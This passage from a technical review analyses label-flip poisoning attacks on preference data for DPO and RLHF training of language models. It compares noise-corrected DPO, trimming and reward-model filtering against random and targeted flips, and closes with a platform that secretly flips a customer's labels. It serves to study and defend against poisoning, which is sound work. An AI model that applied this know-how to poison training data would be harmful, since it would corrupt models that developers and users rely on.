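
L̂(A) = [(1 − ε) · L(A) − ε · L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

Take a pair where A really is better and the model gives that preference a probability of 0.8. Let ε be 0.3.

| | Record prefers A | Record prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.223 | 1.609 |
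| Corrected loss | −0.817 | 2.649 |

Under random flips, the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.817) + 0.3 × 2.649 = 0.223, the loss on the clean label. But if an attacker has chosen to flip this pair, the recorded preference is always B, and the corrected loss is always 2.649. That is further from 0.223 than the uncorrected loss of 1.609. The correction fails here because it assumes that every pair has the same chance of being flipped.

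The gradient shows why this can do real harm. Rearranging the formula that Chowdhury and colleagues give for it, the pull toward the recorded preference is

1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.3, the correction adds 0.75 to the gradient weight of every pair, including pairs the model already fits. When flips are random, the added gradients from wrong and correct labels partly cancel, and what remains is just enough to offset the noise. In a group of similar pairs where an attacker has flipped more than 70% of the labels, too few correct labels remain to counter the flipped ones. The corrected loss then falls without limit as the model grows more certain of the wrong answer.

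Conservative DPO, a more cautious variant, mixes the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other. This subtracts ε from the weight of each gradient update, so the model never becomes fully certain. It still learns whichever preference most of the recorded labels in such a group show.

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, for log-linear policies, noise at rate ε multiplies the bound on the estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε). At 30% noise the factor is 2.5, and offsetting this would take about six times as much data. In their experiments on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's preference data, the corrected loss beat both ordinary and conservative DPO, but the flips were random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found both corrections moderately resilient to flips whose probability depends on the pair, but these flips imitated human error and were not chosen by an attacker. *The Hitchhiker's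 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the corrected loss as a remedy for noisy annotation, with ε between 0.05 and 0.2.

### The correction meets chosen flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested several defences on 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers from Stanford Human Preferences. They trained log-linear policies on 384 frozen features from a small text model and flipped 30% of the labels in one of three ways. Random flips were the baseline. The "largest shift" attack flipped the pairs that move the gradient most. The targeted attack chose flips whose combined shifts push the policy from its starting point in the opposite direction to clean training.

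The table gives the average KL divergence, which measures how far each policy is from the one that ordinary DPO learns from clean labels. Zero means the two policies match exactly.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Largest shift | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Down-weighting high-loss pairs | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
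| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for leaving the starting point | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming plus penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

When Yang and colleagues gave the corrected loss the true flip rate, it removed three-quarters of the damage from random flips but multiplied the damage from targeted flips by 3.7.

The third method, DR-DPO, is a soft version of small-loss filtering. In this test it weighted each pair by p, so a pair whose recorded preference had a probability of 0.9 counted nine times as much as one at 0.1. Once the policy starts to fit the flipped labels, the correct labels that contradict them get high losses and therefore low weights. BadLabel causes the same reversal in image classifiers. DR-DPO also did worse than ordinary DPO on random flips, so the attack doesn't fully explain its poor results.

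Yang and colleagues' own proposal, trimming, deletes the K pairs whose flips would shift the gradient most, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. A flip reverses the direction of a pair's shift without changing its size, so an attacker cannot hide which pairs are the most dangerous. Yang and colleagues proved a limit on how far any K flips can move the trimmed policy if training stays within a bounded region. The limit includes the effect of deleting correct pairs, but it does not guarantee any particular answer.

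Trimming worked almost perfectly against the largest-shift attack because it deleted exactly the pairs the attacker had flipped. Against the targeted attack, trimming alone deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs and did slightly worse than no defence. Adding the penalty reduced the distance to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130.

Despite the improvement, training on the preferences with trimming and the penalty left the policy's weights slightly farther from the clean policy's than they were at the start. They began about 20.2 away and finished 21.2 away. The starting distance is half the 40.3 between the clean policy and the attacker's target, because the target was the mirror image of the clean policy, with the starting point halfway between them.

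These defences are harder to justify against smaller attacks. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. With 20% or 30% of labels flipped, trimming plus the penalty beat ordinary DPO on all three. With 5% flipped, the combination did worse than ordinary DPO on all three, because the penalty did more harm than the attack. They also let the defender choose K by comparing policies with one trained on clean labels, which a real defender would not have. Without the penalty, trimming nothing was best in eight of nine runs, although 20% of the labels were wrong.

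### Filtering by a reward model's disagreement

A defender could instead delete the pairs whose recorded preferences have the highest loss under a reward model. How well this works should depend on which pairs the attacker flipped. If a clean reward model scores the preferred answer four points above the other, flipping the label raises the loss by four. Pathmanathan and colleagues flip pairs with large gaps, so many of their flips would rank near the top by loss under a clean reward model. RLHFPoison chooses pairs with small gaps, so its flips would be hard to tell from ordinary disagreement.

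Shi and colleagues' safety score could also be used to filter out flipped labels. Swapping the two answers reverses the score's sign, so the pairs their attack selects would move from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where their cleaning procedure deletes pairs. This would work if the features came from a reward model trained on clean labels, but a model trained on the flipped labels might have learned to score those pairs the other way.

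The procedure was tested only on data that nobody had attacked. Deleting the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the 3B model's safety score from 94.9 to 96.5. Deleting pairs by reward gap changed each model's safety score by less than a point. These results concern ordinary annotation errors and provide little evidence about recovery from an attack.

Kusaka and colleagues report that existing defences gave limited protection against chosen label flips, both in RLHFPoison and in the label-only attacks from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

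### How far the evidence reaches

The comparisons of random with selected flips use language models of at most 7 billion parameters and reward models of at most 3 billion. Pathmanathan and colleagues fine-tuned their models by training only a small set of added weights. *POISONBENCH*, by Fu, Sharma and colleagues, is broader, covering 22 widely used models and eight scenarios, but its attacks include triggers, so they do not isolate the effect of flipping labels.

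The evidence on noise correction is even narrower. A log-linear policy has no network to train, so its features cannot change in response to the flipped labels. In image classifiers, such changes helped hide the flips from detectors, so the test may understate the problem. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that flipping 30% of the labels is a severe test, and their attacker also knew every pair, every feature and the policy that clean training would produce.

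The attacks on larger models also assume a well-informed attacker. Pathmanathan and colleagues use a copy of the victim model, trained on clean labels, to rank pairs. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% in common, while Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. An attacker who guessed the wrong model would therefore flip mostly different pairs, although the overlap does not show how much weaker the attack would be.

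The company that runs the training can see the whole dataset and train a model on it, while a single annotator is unlikely to do either. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that searches a customer's preference data for pairs on a chosen topic and flips some or all of them before it trains the reward model.
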